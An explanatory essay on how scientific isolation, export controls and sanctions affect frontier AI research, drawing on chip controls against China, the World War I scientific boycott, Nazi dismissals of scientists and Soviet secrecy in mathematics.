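# How Scientific Isolation and Sanctions Affect a Country's Frontier AI Research

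## What does isolation cut off, and what does frontier AI research need?

Scientific isolation is a country's loss of contact with research in the rest of the world. Other governments can cause it by refusing to sell the country equipment or give its scientists visas, and its own government can cause it through secrecy, censorship and travel bans. The Soviet Union experienced both kinds of isolation for decades. The subject has returned with artificial intelligence, because the United States has placed increasingly tight limits on the sale of advanced chips to China since October 2022. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary of the latest rule, describes the aim as limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Supporters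 of such limits think they preserve a lead. Critics think they teach the rival to do without American chips, and some worry that AI safety researchers will lose touch with one another.

### Four channels

Foreign research reaches a country through four channels: ideas, people, equipment and markets. Ideas come in papers, textbooks, computer code and conference talks, so a student in Lagos can read this morning what a laboratory in Toronto posted last night. People bring what they learned elsewhere, as when a chemist comes home after five years in a foreign group and runs the new laboratory the way the old one worked. Equipment includes the microscopes, servers and chips that universities order from abroad, along with spare parts and software updates. Markets provide money and feedback, as when a company that sells software abroad earns money for the next version and learns from its customers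 there what is broken.

Isolation can cut off personal contact while leaving published research available. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) describes how Soviet engineers in the early 1950s followed Western computing through the technical literature but had hardly any personal contact with the people who did the work. The first complete Western computer to reach them, a British Elliott 802, arrived only in 1959. The Soviet Union also had nothing like the American salesmen who went from office to office with cash registers and adding machines. American computer makers inherited those salesmen's customers, whose demands often led to technical advances.

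### Who closes them, and how

Isolation can be imposed by other states' restrictions or self-imposed through a state's own secrecy, censorship and travel bans. According to Goodman, much of the early Soviet distance from Western computing was self-imposed, because Moscow "opted for a distant relationship" with a field the United States dominated and limited its citizens' foreign travel, which kept out technology that personal contact could have brought in.

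Learning from past cases requires separating the effects of foreign embargoes from those of a country's self-imposed isolation. An embargo on a country that has already closed itself off may add little damage, and lifting it may repair little. Someone who attributes the whole Soviet lag to Western restrictions will therefore overestimate the effect of new ones.

Restrictions from outside take two main legal forms, export controls and sanctions. Export controls forbid the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to certain countries or firms, or require a license for it. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a license to send AI chips to a company that is headquartered in China, or whose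 ultimate parent is, even if the company itself operates elsewhere. Sanctions are wider penalties on a country, firm or person, such as bans on trade, payments or services. They can harm research unintentionally. For example, a ban on payments may stop a university from renewing its journal subscriptions.

One Cold War scandal involved both export controls and sanctions. In the early 1980s the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian state company Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with computerized controls for machine tools, which helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines. The sale broke the rules of CoCom, the committee through which Western allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. According to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Washington responded with sanctions on the Norwegian supplier and a ban on imports of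 Toshiba products. The sanctions thus punished firms in allied countries for breaking an export control.

### What a frontier AI project consumes

Building a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that over 100 experts helped produce. Much of the money goes to compute, the processing power of specialized chips. During training, a model learns from data as software repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, called weights. The first and most compute-intensive stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference, the use of the finished model to produce answers, takes compute every time someone asks a question.

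*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' total spending on research compute with the estimated cost of the training runs that produced their released models. Those runs took 9.6 percent of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent in 2024, 12.3 percent of Z.ai's $216 million and 22.6 percent of MiniMax's $141 million. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The estimates have wide error bars, and spending is only a rough guide to how much computation was done, because chips stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

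Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between research and inference for around a billion users. If the 2024 ratio still held in 2025, the runs behind the company's released models used only about a twentieth of its compute.

A shortage of chips limits both the size of the models a country can train and the number of ideas its researchers can try. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that researchers need experiments to develop and check methods that get more out of the same chips, so restrictions on compute may slow this algorithmic progress as well. Labs now also run AI agents internally to write code and do research, a use of compute that *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) counts separately from training models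 and from serving customers. To the extent that agents do the research, a shortage of chips also reduces the research labor available to a country.

Denain and Wu give a counterargument. Much of a leader's spending goes to finding out what works, so a follower who learns the answer can skip many of the failed experiments and reach the same result for a fraction of the cost. If that is right, we would expect lagging companies to put a larger share of their research compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

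Frontier AI research needs data as well as compute. Teams building leading models gather training data from across the internet and put a lot of work into filtering out duplicates and harmful material. Developers in almost any country can access much of the raw web, but companies usually keep their cleaned datasets private, along with their records of what users asked and how they reacted.

Researchers publish many AI methods, and some developers describe their models in detail. But Bengio and colleagues found that outsiders know little about how companies build most advanced models, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. This commercial secrecy keeps a frontier lab's best methods from domestic and foreign rivals alike, and state-imposed isolation is an additional barrier.

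Frontier AI research depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by working with those who already have it. Papers don't contain it. An engineer who has kept a training run going through weeks of hardware failures knows which warning signs to ignore, but would struggle to write down the rule. People with this experience are expensive. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, reports that research staff account for a quarter to a half of the cost of developing a frontier model, and chips for roughly half to two-thirds. It also cites modelling by Epoch AI in which the hardware and energy cost of a final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, single runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

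Few domestic budgets can keep up with growth like that, so the fourth channel, access to foreign customers and capital, matters too. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Anthropic's reported bill for rented computing in 2025 was $6.8 billion, against revenue of $4.5 billion, and OpenAI's was $16.3 billion. Customers paid for part of this and investors covered the rest. A developer that cannot sell or raise money abroad needs a very large home market or very generous state funding.

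### What travels and what stays put

Goodman's article separates technology from products, which is a better way to sort these inputs than any list of goods. Goodman defines technology as the know-how needed to specify, design, build, maintain and use a product. A country that buys a jet engine may still not know how to cast the turbine blades. Selling a product transfers technology only when the product reveals some of that know-how. *Selling the Russians the Rope?* recounts that American critics used the same reasoning against the export controls of the 1970s, which they said focused too much on products and too little on skills.

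An AI chip is close to a pure product. It reveals very little about how to make another one, but its owner can use it immediately. Chip sales are so contentious because "use" is also on Goodman's list. An engineer who trains models on imported chips learns a great deal about training models but nothing about manufacturing chips. Supporters of sales argue that the buyer therefore stays dependent on the seller, while opponents point to what the buyer learns about training models.

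Chips are physical objects, so a government can count them and stop them at a port, though smugglers get some through. But limits on shipments alone don't stop buyers from renting the use of chips in a data center in another country, which is called remote access. Even OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies. BIS (2026) issued a rule in November to keep buyers from using remote access to get around the limits.

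AI models reveal far more to their users than chips do. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The download does not always include the training data or code, so users may get the model's abilities without everything needed to reproduce it. Even a model kept on private servers reveals something with each answer. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have used this method to build highly capable models from as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation requires a stronger model that already exists, developers can use it to follow the frontier but not to advance it directly.

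Published methods, open-weight models and text from the web cross borders easily. So does the news that something is possible, which border controls can't stop and which helps researchers elsewhere decide what to aim for. Chips are harder to move across borders, and money crosses when the law and investors allow it. Tacit knowledge moves only when people do, and a foreign government can stop them by refusing a visa, or their own government by refusing a passport.

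### Three outcomes, and the Soviet comparison

Isolation can affect three aspects of a country's AI that are easy to confuse. The first is diffusion, the spread of a capability from those who first had it to others. The second is the quality of AI safety research, the work of testing, understanding and controlling AI systems so that they do not cause serious harm. The third is the speed of catching up, which two measures help to track. The compute gap is the ratio between the computing power available to two countries' developers. The capability gap is how many months later one country's best models reach the level that another's had reached. This gap can also be measured between other groups of models. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

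These outcomes may not change together. A state with a tenth of its rival's compute could trail by only a few months if its developers are good at copying. Chip limits might fail to stop last year's capabilities from spreading but still determine who gets next year's first. A policy that slows a rival could also leave the rival's engineers building powerful systems with less knowledge of how others have made theirs safe.

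People look first to the Soviet Union for evidence on these questions. Galeev and Sastry call CoCom the longest case study of high-tech export controls in a contest between powers. The Soviet Union also had scientific talent, which makes the comparison interesting. In 1951 it became the first country in continental Europe to run a stored-program electronic computer, which holds its instructions in memory, but it then fell steadily behind the United States. Few other cases, if any, combine both kinds of isolation with a strong start and a long decline in a technology that resembles today's.

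China differs from the Soviet Union in ways that matter for each channel. Galeev and Sastry point out that Soviet computers rarely sold even in the rest of the Eastern bloc. China, by contrast, has export markets, and Chinese recruiters have hired specialists from ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, and TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. Soviet computing also had a problem unrelated to closed borders. Planners judged a computer factory mainly by how many central processors it made, so its managers had little reason to care whether customers could get their machines repaired. By 1979, Goodman thought this way of running an economy had become a bigger obstacle to Soviet computing than the state of its technology.

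## How much research is lost when scientists are cut off from foreign work?

The Soviet Union faced Western embargoes, its own travel bans and bad planning at the same time, so its decline in computing isn't a measure of the damage from isolation alone. To measure that, economists look for an event that suddenly cut some scientists off from foreign work but not similar ones. The First World War comes close, and *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) uses it to produce what is probably the best causal estimate so far.

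### How the war divided science

Before 1914, German scientists had won more than 40 percent of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, the British 20 percent and the French 15 percent. World War I split the leading scientific countries into the Allies (Britain, France and later the United States) and the Central Powers (chiefly Germany and Austria-Hungary). Chemists on both sides developed poison gas. In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals, including 14 Nobel laureates in science, signed a manifesto that defended the killing of Belgian civilians.

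Allied scientists responded with a boycott, founding the International Research Council, which shut colleagues from the Central countries out of scientific associations and meetings. The ban on Germans covered every international conference in 1919 and about half by 1925, and formally ended in 1926. Although the Allies imposed this isolation, both sides took part in it. In an LMU interview, *Science is always best when international collaboration is involved* (2022), Waldinger says that neither side ordered the other's journals.

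Iaria and colleagues used the arrival dates that Harvard's librarians stamped on journal issues to measure how long foreign journals took to get there. Before the First World War, the German chemistry journal *Zeitschrift für Analytische Chemie* arrived about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100. Delivery of the British journal *Nature* slowed only from 10 days to 27. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. Germany sent 70 delegates to the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1912 and none in 1920 or 1924.

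### Ignorance or hostility

Iaria and colleagues examined the references in 35,126 papers published in leading journals between 1905 and 1930. They sorted references to work from the previous five years by whether it came from home, friendly foreign countries or the other camp. After 1914, the share of references to the other camp fell by about 85 percent relative to the share for research from home. References to friendly countries fell by about half. Papers from neutral countries showed no such drop in citations to the warring camps.

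Scientists may have cited the other side's recent work less because they no longer knew it, or because they knew it and refused to credit an enemy. Scientists who refused to cite the enemy would also have stopped citing its prewar papers, which were already in libraries, but citations to those papers did not fall after 1914. The drop in citations to recent work also barely changed when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, whose part in the gas war had caused the most resentment.

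The two camps' research also became less similar. Iaria and colleagues used software to compare the meanings of paper titles and found that similarity to the other camp's papers fell by almost half a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread) relative to papers from home. It recovered slowly during the 1920s. Two separated groups might explore more ideas than one, so this divergence was not necessarily bad for science. To find out whether isolation did harm, the researchers looked at output.

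### Biochemists against biologists

American biochemists and biologists went through the First World War in the same country, but they had relied on foreign research to very different degrees. Before the war, 32 percent of the most important recent papers that US biochemists cited came from the opposing camp, mostly from Germany, compared with 6 percent for US biologists. If losing touch with German research does harm, the biochemists' output should have fallen relative to the biologists' after 1914.

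Iaria and colleagues made this comparison for every combination of field and country in their data. They followed 8,734 scientists from 1905 to 1930 and included only people who held a university post by 1914, so that newcomers of a different quality could not change the averages. Their method, called difference-in-differences, fits an equation that looks like this in simplified form:

papers by a scientist in a given year = β × (the field's prewar reliance on the other camp's best work) × (0 up to 1914, 1 afterwards) + scientist effect + year effect + other controls

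Reliance is the share of a field's prewar references that went to top papers from the other camp. The scientist effect accounts for some people always publishing more than others. The year effect removes anything that hit all scientists equally, such as general wartime disruption. β is the extra change after 1914 for scientists who had depended on the other side.

When Iaria and colleagues counted only the top 1 percent of papers as the best work, they estimated β at about −1.73. A field that had sent six more of every 100 references to the other camp's top papers therefore lost about 0.1 standard deviations more output. US biochemistry and US biology differed by roughly this much. US biochemists each published 0.15 fewer papers a year than if they had kept pace with US biologists, a drop of 33 percent. Physicists in Italy, who had relied on the other camp more than almost anyone, fell 55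 percent behind a hypothetical field that had cited top work only from home.

These losses are relative. Average output fell for everyone during the war, and the method removes that shared decline, so the 33 percent is the gap between two groups of scientists, not the share of American science that was lost. If isolation also hurt the biologists a little, the biochemists' true loss was larger than estimated.

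The biochemists in the example belonged to the side that organized the boycott. According to Iaria and colleagues, citations to the other camp fell somewhat more among Allied scientists than among Central ones. A country that cuts off a rival also loses whatever its own scientists were learning from that rival.

### Could the war itself explain the gap?

A world war disrupts research in many ways, some of which might have hit the fields that relied on foreign work hardest. Iaria and colleagues checked whether more scientists in those fields had died by matching more than 6,500 obituaries to their list of scientists. The scientists did not die at an unusual rate during the war, and those who had relied on foreign work were no more likely to die than the rest.

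They also compared scientists only with others in the same camp, field and year, for example Allied chemists in 1919 with one another. This removes the effect of any shock that hit all of them, including the time Allied chemists spent organizing the boycott. The gap remained, as it did when they allowed for combat on a country's territory and deaths per head, dropped chemists altogether, or counted only papers in journals from a scientist's own camp, in case hostile editors had been rejecting papers.

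The timing also fits, since output in fields that relied on the other camp dropped sharply after 1914 and had not recovered by 1930, four years after the boycott ended. Before the war, these fields were catching up with the others, so the estimate may be too low. The same pattern appears within the United States, where no battles took place, though that test covers only 11 fields and the result just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

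These checks can't show which part of the isolation did the damage, because journals, conferences and personal contact were all cut off at the same time. The estimate therefore combines the harm from losing access to published research and from losing contact with foreign scientists.

### The best papers and the best scientists

Access to the very best work mattered most. Iaria and colleagues repeated the analysis, defining frontier research as the top 1, 3 or 5 percent of papers in each field by citations to date. For the same amount of reliance, the loss was more than twice as large for the top 1 percent as for the top 3 percent, and more than four times as large as for the top 5 percent. The margins of error are wide, so the exact multiples are unreliable, but the top 1 percent produced the largest effect on every kind of output they measured.

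The average paper cited the other camp's top 3 percent of papers about twice as often as its top 1 percent, which makes the comparison easy to misread. A rough calculation gives about the same total loss for an average field under both definitions. Nearly all the damage therefore seems to have come from losing access to the top 1 percent, with the next 2 percent adding very little. Nobody in 1914 had a list of those top papers, because the ranking uses a century of later citations.

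Scientists who had published more than the median before the war lost 5 to 15 times as much output, in absolute terms, as those below it. Absolute loss is the right measure for scientific progress as a whole. But the less productive scientists lost a larger share of their prewar output, so it would be wrong to conclude that ordinary researchers can manage without foreign contact.

Isolation severely reduced breakthroughs, which Iaria and colleagues identified by taking each Nobel nominee's most cited paper from before the final nomination. In fields that depended on foreign work, a scientist's prewar chance of producing such a paper in a given year was about one in a thousand. The estimated fall after 1914 for a field like US biochemistry was about as large as that chance, so they conclude that isolation effectively eliminated it. That may be a little strong, since both numbers are rounded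 and rest on 234 nominees, but the fall is statistically significant under all three definitions of the frontier.

Iaria and colleagues used new words in paper titles to measure new concepts, then searched 2.5 million US patents for those words. "Magnetron," the name of a device later used in radar and microwave ovens, first appeared in a journal in 1923 and occurs more than 9,500 times in the patents. After 1914, US biochemists introduced 0.07 standard deviations fewer new words than US biologists, and patents granted 15 to 30 years later used the biochemists' words 0.05 standard deviations less. Isolation therefore affected technology as well as academic science, though these two effects are smaller than the effect on papers.

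In the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Historikerin* (2022), the historian Lorraine Daston opposed cutting ties with Russian scientists and said that boycotts of science had achieved very little in the past. According to Diplomatic Courier's *Scientific sanctions do not work*, German scientists continued to thrive in radioactivity research, chemistry and eugenics between the wars, despite their exclusion from international bodies.

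Both views can be true even if the average loss is large. Daston's remark is about what boycotts achieve, and a boycott can slow research without changing any government's behavior. Germany was also a world leader in chemistry, so its chemists already had much of the best work at home. The biochemists' example suggests that such fields lose least.

The boycott also did not cut off everyone. In 1922, while it was still in force, the physicist Niels Bohr came from neutral Denmark to Göttingen and lectured on his latest theories of the atom. Werner Heisenberg, a future Nobel laureate, was in the audience.

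### Lost people and lost buildings

The boycott interrupted contact but left scientists and their laboratories in place. Later events in Germany show what happens when a country loses scientists or laboratories. In 1933, two months after taking power, the Nazi government began to dismiss Jewish scientists and political opponents from the universities. About 15 percent of scientists lost their posts, among them Albert Einstein, Max Born and Fritz Haber. During the Second World War, Allied bombs destroyed university buildings in some cities but not in others.

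Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared departments that lost scientists to dismissal or buildings to bombing with departments that did not. Losing 10 percent of its scientists cut a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10 percent of its buildings cut it by about 0.05. Bombed departments had recovered by 1961, but departments that had lost scientists were still producing less almost 50 years after the dismissals.

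Losing star scientists did much more harm than other dismissals, because stars attract other successful researchers, so a department that loses its best physicist in 1933 may also fail to hire a good one in 1950. In the LMU interview, Waldinger explains that doctoral students who stayed in weakened departments published less, and that fewer of them became professors.

By dismissing scientists, the Nazi government damaged German research and helped its rivals. Many of the dismissed scientists went to Britain and the United States, and American chemists' patenting rose substantially in the newcomers' fields. Unlike destroyed buildings, scientists lost to one country often go to work for another. A government that wants to weaken a rival's research should therefore be cautious about refusing visas to the rival's scientists, since a refusal may keep them at home.

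Ganguli and Waldinger found in *War and Science in Ukraine* that Ukrainian scientists' paper output had fallen by about 10 percent since the Russian invasion. About 5 percent of the most prolific scientists were publishing with a foreign affiliation, 22 percent of top universities had suffered physical destruction, and collaborations with Russian scientists had fallen by more than 40 percent. Papers appear months or years after the research is done, so the early drop in output probably understates the damage.

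### How far the results carry to AI

AI researchers post most of their public work as preprints, papers that go online before any journal reviews them. A German article that took 500 days to reach Harvard in 1917 would now arrive in seconds. Published research is therefore much harder to cut off than it was during the war, and it would be wrong to apply the 33 percent figure directly to AI.

Iaria and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that the main difficulty with access today is picking out the few important papers from the millions published each year, a skill people learn mostly from leading scientists. In their summary for LSE Business Review, they conclude that open access to journals may solve only part of the problem. This is plausible in AI, but their data don't test it directly.

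By 1927 German journals were reaching Harvard almost as quickly as before the war, yet papers published in the years after the boycott still cited the other camp much less than papers had before 1914. This is weak evidence that restoring delivery alone did not restore the old citation habits. Part of the drop comes from how citations are counted, because the references of a paper from 1928 reach back to 1924, when the boycott was still on.

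Commercial secrecy is a bigger difference between 1914 and now. In 1914, anyone who could get the journals could read the top 1 percent of research, whereas many of the best AI methods are trade secrets. A startup in California can still hire an engineer who knows them, but this is much harder for a laboratory in an isolated country. If unpublished methods now matter most, isolation does harm mainly by stopping people from moving, and free preprints offer little protection.

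Waldinger's comparison is hardest to apply to equipment. On an LSE blog, Waldinger warned that science had come to rely much more on expensive equipment, such as particle accelerators, so it was unclear how far the historical findings could guide current policy. By 2022 he was more confident and told LMU that research had not changed all that much, since universities still worked in a similar way. That may be true of universities, but companies train most leading AI models, and they need chips to train those models and to run the AI agents that now do some of their research. Losing chips surely has more than a quarter of the effect of losing people.

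Bombing was also a single shock, and German universities could rebuild once the war was over. Export controls last for years, and the loss grows as other countries buy newer and faster chips. The recovery by 1961 would be a good guide only if the restricted country found another supplier or learned to make the chips itself.

Waldinger's results can support either side of the debate over chip controls. Opponents can argue that the controls restrict physical resources, a loss from which German departments eventually recovered, and don't remove scientists, whose loss did lasting harm. Supporters can reply that the bombed departments may have needed more than a decade to recover, and that a delay of even a few years matters a lot in a field as fast-moving as AI. The two sides mostly disagree about how long a lead must last to be useful, and we can't determine that from the history of German universities.

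Both studies also measure original research, through papers, prizes and patents. A country can catch up in AI partly by copying, so the 33 percent loss is better evidence about its chances of making the next breakthrough than about how many months its models will trail. Recent studies of friction between American and Chinese scientists are closer to present conditions, but they cover a few years at most. Soviet mathematics provides the best evidence of how decades of isolation affected people who needed little equipment.

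## How did secrecy and closed borders shape Soviet science?

Soviet mathematicians were isolated mostly by their own government, which decided who could travel, what scientists could publish and which foreign articles they could read.

### First departments, permits and opened letters

Every significant Soviet organization had a "first department," an office that handled secret correspondence and stored secret papers under the direct supervision of the security police. In *Secrecy and State Capacity*, a review of two decades of research in the former Soviet archives, Harrison (2017) describes the underlying principle that nobody had a right to know anything and superiors gave information only to people who needed it for a task. Officials treated even harvests and crime rates as secret.

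Soviet scientists needed permission for most contact with foreigners. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, report that the authorities read all correspondence with American mathematicians. Nobody could publish a paper, even at home, without a certificate that it revealed no secrets, and publishing abroad took special permission. Anyone going to a foreign conference had to submit the full text of the talk for approval. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, report that the authorities blacklisted many researchers for their "tainted" backgrounds and that most approved trips were to Eastern Europe.

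In the late 1940s an American who had read a paper by the Soviet scientist Yakov Tsypkin sent him a letter. The security police summoned Tsypkin, investigated him at length and nearly arrested him. The rules were milder thirty years later, but still obstructed collaboration. After Victor Kac defected in 1977, he and his former adviser, who had stayed behind, published joint work under the invented Italian names Gatti and Viniberghi because a paper under their own names would have needed official permission. At the end of the Soviet period, Moscow's international telephone exchange had 16 circuits for calls to the United States.

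Soviet censors also removed material from foreign publications. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, the academician Vitali Goldanski complained in a popular magazine that copies of *Nature* and *Science* showed signs of censorship even at major institutes. According to The Scientist's *Soviet Scientist Raps Secrecy*, he listed "Nuclear Energy after Chernobyl" among the articles removed from foreign journals.

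The controls also cut Soviet researchers off from one another. In 1962–63, the Leningrad mathematician Olga Bondareva worked out when a group of players can share their gains so that no subgroup would do better by leaving. The American Lloyd Shapley independently published the same result in 1967, and it became a classic theorem of game theory. In 1971 one of her students applied to emigrate to Israel, and Bondareva objected to the antisemitic tone of the meeting called to expel him from the Communist youth organization. Her department forced her out. Boldyrev (2024), in *Soviet Mathematics and Economic Theory in the Past Century*, writes that she was shut out of Leningrad's game theory community, partly because of a strained relationship with her former supervisor, and that the authorities never let her accept her many invitations abroad.

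The ordinary job system separated some researchers from their colleagues, because graduates had to work for three years wherever the state sent them. A specialist in algorithmic information theory, which measures how briefly a computer program can describe a piece of data, recalls being posted to Ufa, where nobody shared his interests. Leonid Levin, the field's leading young researcher, constantly expected the secret services to get him fired and sent out of Moscow, and he eventually left the country. V'yugin (2019), in *Kolmogorov complexity in the USSR (1975–1982)*, calls these years the subject's "dark ages."

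### The Luzin affair and the 1947 law

Soviet mathematics was much more open before the mid-1930s. In 1935 leading American, European and Soviet topologists met in Moscow, where they discovered that Andrei Kolmogorov and the American James Alexander had independently invented the same important tool, cohomology. According to Boldyrev, this was the last such gathering before decades without personal contact.

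The following year *Pravda* attacked Nikolai Luzin, a senior Moscow mathematician, for anti-Soviet behavior. One charge was that he saved his main results for foreign journals. Luzin's former students, including Kolmogorov, joined in the public criticism. Stalin spared Luzin's life, but Luzin lost his academic posts. The affair led Soviet mathematicians to publish almost exclusively in Soviet journals and in Russian from then on.

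In June 1947 Stalin sharply raised the penalties for disclosing state secrets by accident or negligence. Spies already faced the harshest punishments, so the new law mainly frightened ordinary officials. The same month, a tribunal publicly shamed two cancer researchers, Nina Klyueva and Grigory Roskin, because one of their manuscripts had reached American scientists.

Harrison traced the law's effects in the records of the labor camps, whose existence was secret. A camp commandant could no longer legally order food or pay a supplier, because doing either revealed that the camp existed. Officials protected themselves by writing to their superiors and setting up working groups, which debated solutions for years without adopting any. The instructions for handling secret documents were themselves "top secret," so officials cleared only for "secret" papers could not read the rules they had to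 follow. Work slowed for a while but continued, because people found ways around the rules. These records concern camps, but nearly all Soviet scientists also worked for the state, and they had the same reason to say less to colleagues.

Secrecy also consumed working time. First departments tracked every secret document from creation to destruction, and since the tracking system was itself secret, clerks had to track its receipts and inventories too. In the archive of the Lithuanian KGB for 1954 to 1982, Harrison found that at least a third of the paperwork only kept track of other secret paperwork. He warns that the figure may not be representative, because the archived files may differ from everything the office produced, and a ministry for light industry or cinema might have had a much smaller share. Even so, the Soviet burden looks about ten times heavier than that of modern democracies,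 according to Harrison's *Secret Leviathan* (2023).

Harrison thinks that a little secrecy strengthens a state, but that the Soviet Union had far more than was useful. Åslund (2023), reviewing Harrison's book, doubts that even a little secrecy helps, because the Nordic countries have been unusually transparent since the eighteenth century and have some of the most capable governments in the world.

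Vetting for access to secrets also did damage by limiting who could hold responsible jobs in research and industry. In one Lithuanian city, the KGB held 128 pieces of compromising evidence on 79 people in senior posts. Only three concerned anything the person was currently doing. Most of the rest concerned relatives, childhood or events in the 1940s, which are weak evidence of loyalty and irrelevant to ability. However, many people with bad files kept their jobs.

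### A strong but different mathematics

Secrecy and closed borders did not prevent Soviet mathematicians from becoming some of the best in the world. Borjas and Doran compared the papers that Soviet and American mathematicians published between 1984 and 1989. Americans wrote about three times as many overall, so if mathematicians in both countries had worked on the same subjects in the same proportions, each field would have had roughly one Soviet paper for every three American ones. Instead, there were 1.4 Soviet papers for every American paper in integral equations, and about one for every 17 in statistics.

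Soviet and American work in mathematics and related fields diverged for several reasons. In Moscow, Kolmogorov built a school around probability and related subjects and attracted the young Vladimir Arnold, who founded another field. American students at Princeton and Harvard had different teachers and learned different mathematics. Soviet research that needed equipment got little funding, which held back computer science. Statistics was probably weak because it was politically dangerous, according to Lawrence Shepp, a mathematician at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, who knew some of his Soviet counterparts. Statisticians need real data, and the state kept much of its data secret. Closed borders let these differences persist, even those they hadn't created, because few people moved between the two communities and brought their interests with them.

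Isolation may still have harmed Soviet mathematics, since the data can't show how good it would have been with open borders. The Soviet Union also had more than 12,000 mathematicians, enough to sustain several schools of its own, which few countries could match. And mathematics benefited from the troubles of other subjects. Agrawal and colleagues cite the historian Loren Graham's explanation that it attracted great minds because it was detached from politics and offered prestige and good pay. Some of those people might have become economists or biologists in a freer country.

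Isolation also caused foreigners to miss Soviet results. American organizations had been translating Soviet journals since 1949, but translated work could still go unnoticed. In January 1962 NASA announced that a satellite had found an unexpected radiation belt around the Earth. Soviet rockets had discovered it in 1959, and English translations of the reports had appeared in 1960 and 1961.

Books were harder to get than articles, and Soviet scientists often put their best work in books. Borjas and Doran cite a finding by the economists Ran Abramitzky and Isabelle Sin that very few of the Eastern bloc's books in the hard sciences were ever published in English. In *Book Translations as Idea Flows* (2014), Abramitzky and Sin showed that translations of Western books into the languages of formerly communist countries quickly rose about fivefold after communism fell. In the sciences, they reached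 the level normal among Western countries.

After 1990, the share of American mathematicians' citations that went to Soviet work roughly tripled. Citations to papers written before the Soviet collapse also rose, to about 40 percent above their earlier trend, even though American libraries had held many of those papers for years. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had spent 20 years looking for the solution to a problem, asking everyone in America who might know it. Then a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, told him that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

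### What happened when mathematicians left

Of the 12,224 Soviet mathematicians in Borjas and Doran's data, 1,051 (about 9 percent) emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, including 336 who went to the United States. Before 1992, those 336 had each published about ten more papers than colleagues who stayed. Between 1992 and 2008, they each published about 20 more than the average American mathematician.

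After the Soviet mathematicians arrived, American mathematicians whose research overlapped most with Soviet work published less than expected from their earlier records. They also wrote fewer outstanding papers and more often moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. The newcomers' papers roughly made up for the loss, so total output barely changed. Borjas and Doran attribute this to competition for a limited number of university posts and journal pages. In 1991, 12 percent of new American mathematics PhDs were unemployed. Total output may therefore understate the benefit, because a field with a fixed number of jobs can improve without growing.

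Agrawal and colleagues found signs that Soviet mathematical knowledge had spread abroad. They compared subfields where Soviet mathematicians had been strongest with those where they had been weakest, and left out papers with Soviet authors. After 1990, researchers elsewhere cited more Soviet work in the strong subfields. The average number of authors per paper rose from 1.34 to 1.78 in the strong subfields and from 1.26 to 1.55 in the weak ones. They think mathematicians specialized and worked together more because there was suddenly more to know. Competition for jobs might also have made teams larger, but teams grew in Japan too, which received few Soviet emigrants.

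### Isolation or ideology?

The Communist Party treated mathematics, genetics and economics very differently, although scholars in all three worked behind the same closed borders. In genetics it backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who denied the existence of genes and claimed that plants could pass on traits acquired from their surroundings. The police arrested the country's leading plant geneticist, Nikolai Vavilov, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. A 1948 session of the agricultural academy denounced genetics and effectively destroyed it as a discipline, as Huxley's *How Cybernetics Ceased to Be a Pseudoscience* recounts. Lysenko kept much of his power until the fall of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964.

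In the 1920s, Soviet economics was as respected internationally as Soviet mathematics. In 1928 the state broke up the leading economics research institute and persecuted many of its members. Within a decade, most of the surviving economists had given up the subject.

The career of Leonid Kantorovich shows that politics at home was a bigger problem than closed borders. In 1938 engineers from the plywood industry asked him how to get the most output from their machines. In response he developed linear programming, a way to find the best plan when resources are limited. His method calculates how much one more unit of each scarce resource would add to output. These values behave like prices, which made them ideologically suspect in a planned economy. Soviet economists could have read his first account in Russian in 1939, but politics kept them from using it. He had written a book on the economic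 uses by 1942, but it did not appear until 1959. American economists, who had developed similar methods independently, adopted them quickly, and in 1975 Kantorovich shared the Nobel prize in economics with one of them, Tjalling Koopmans.

Lev Pontryagin's maximum principle, a method for finding the best course of action over time, came out of the Soviet military's interest in how aircraft chase and evade each other. An English translation appeared in 1962, and young economists at Stanford were soon using the method to study economic growth. Soviet economists adopted it later and used it much less.

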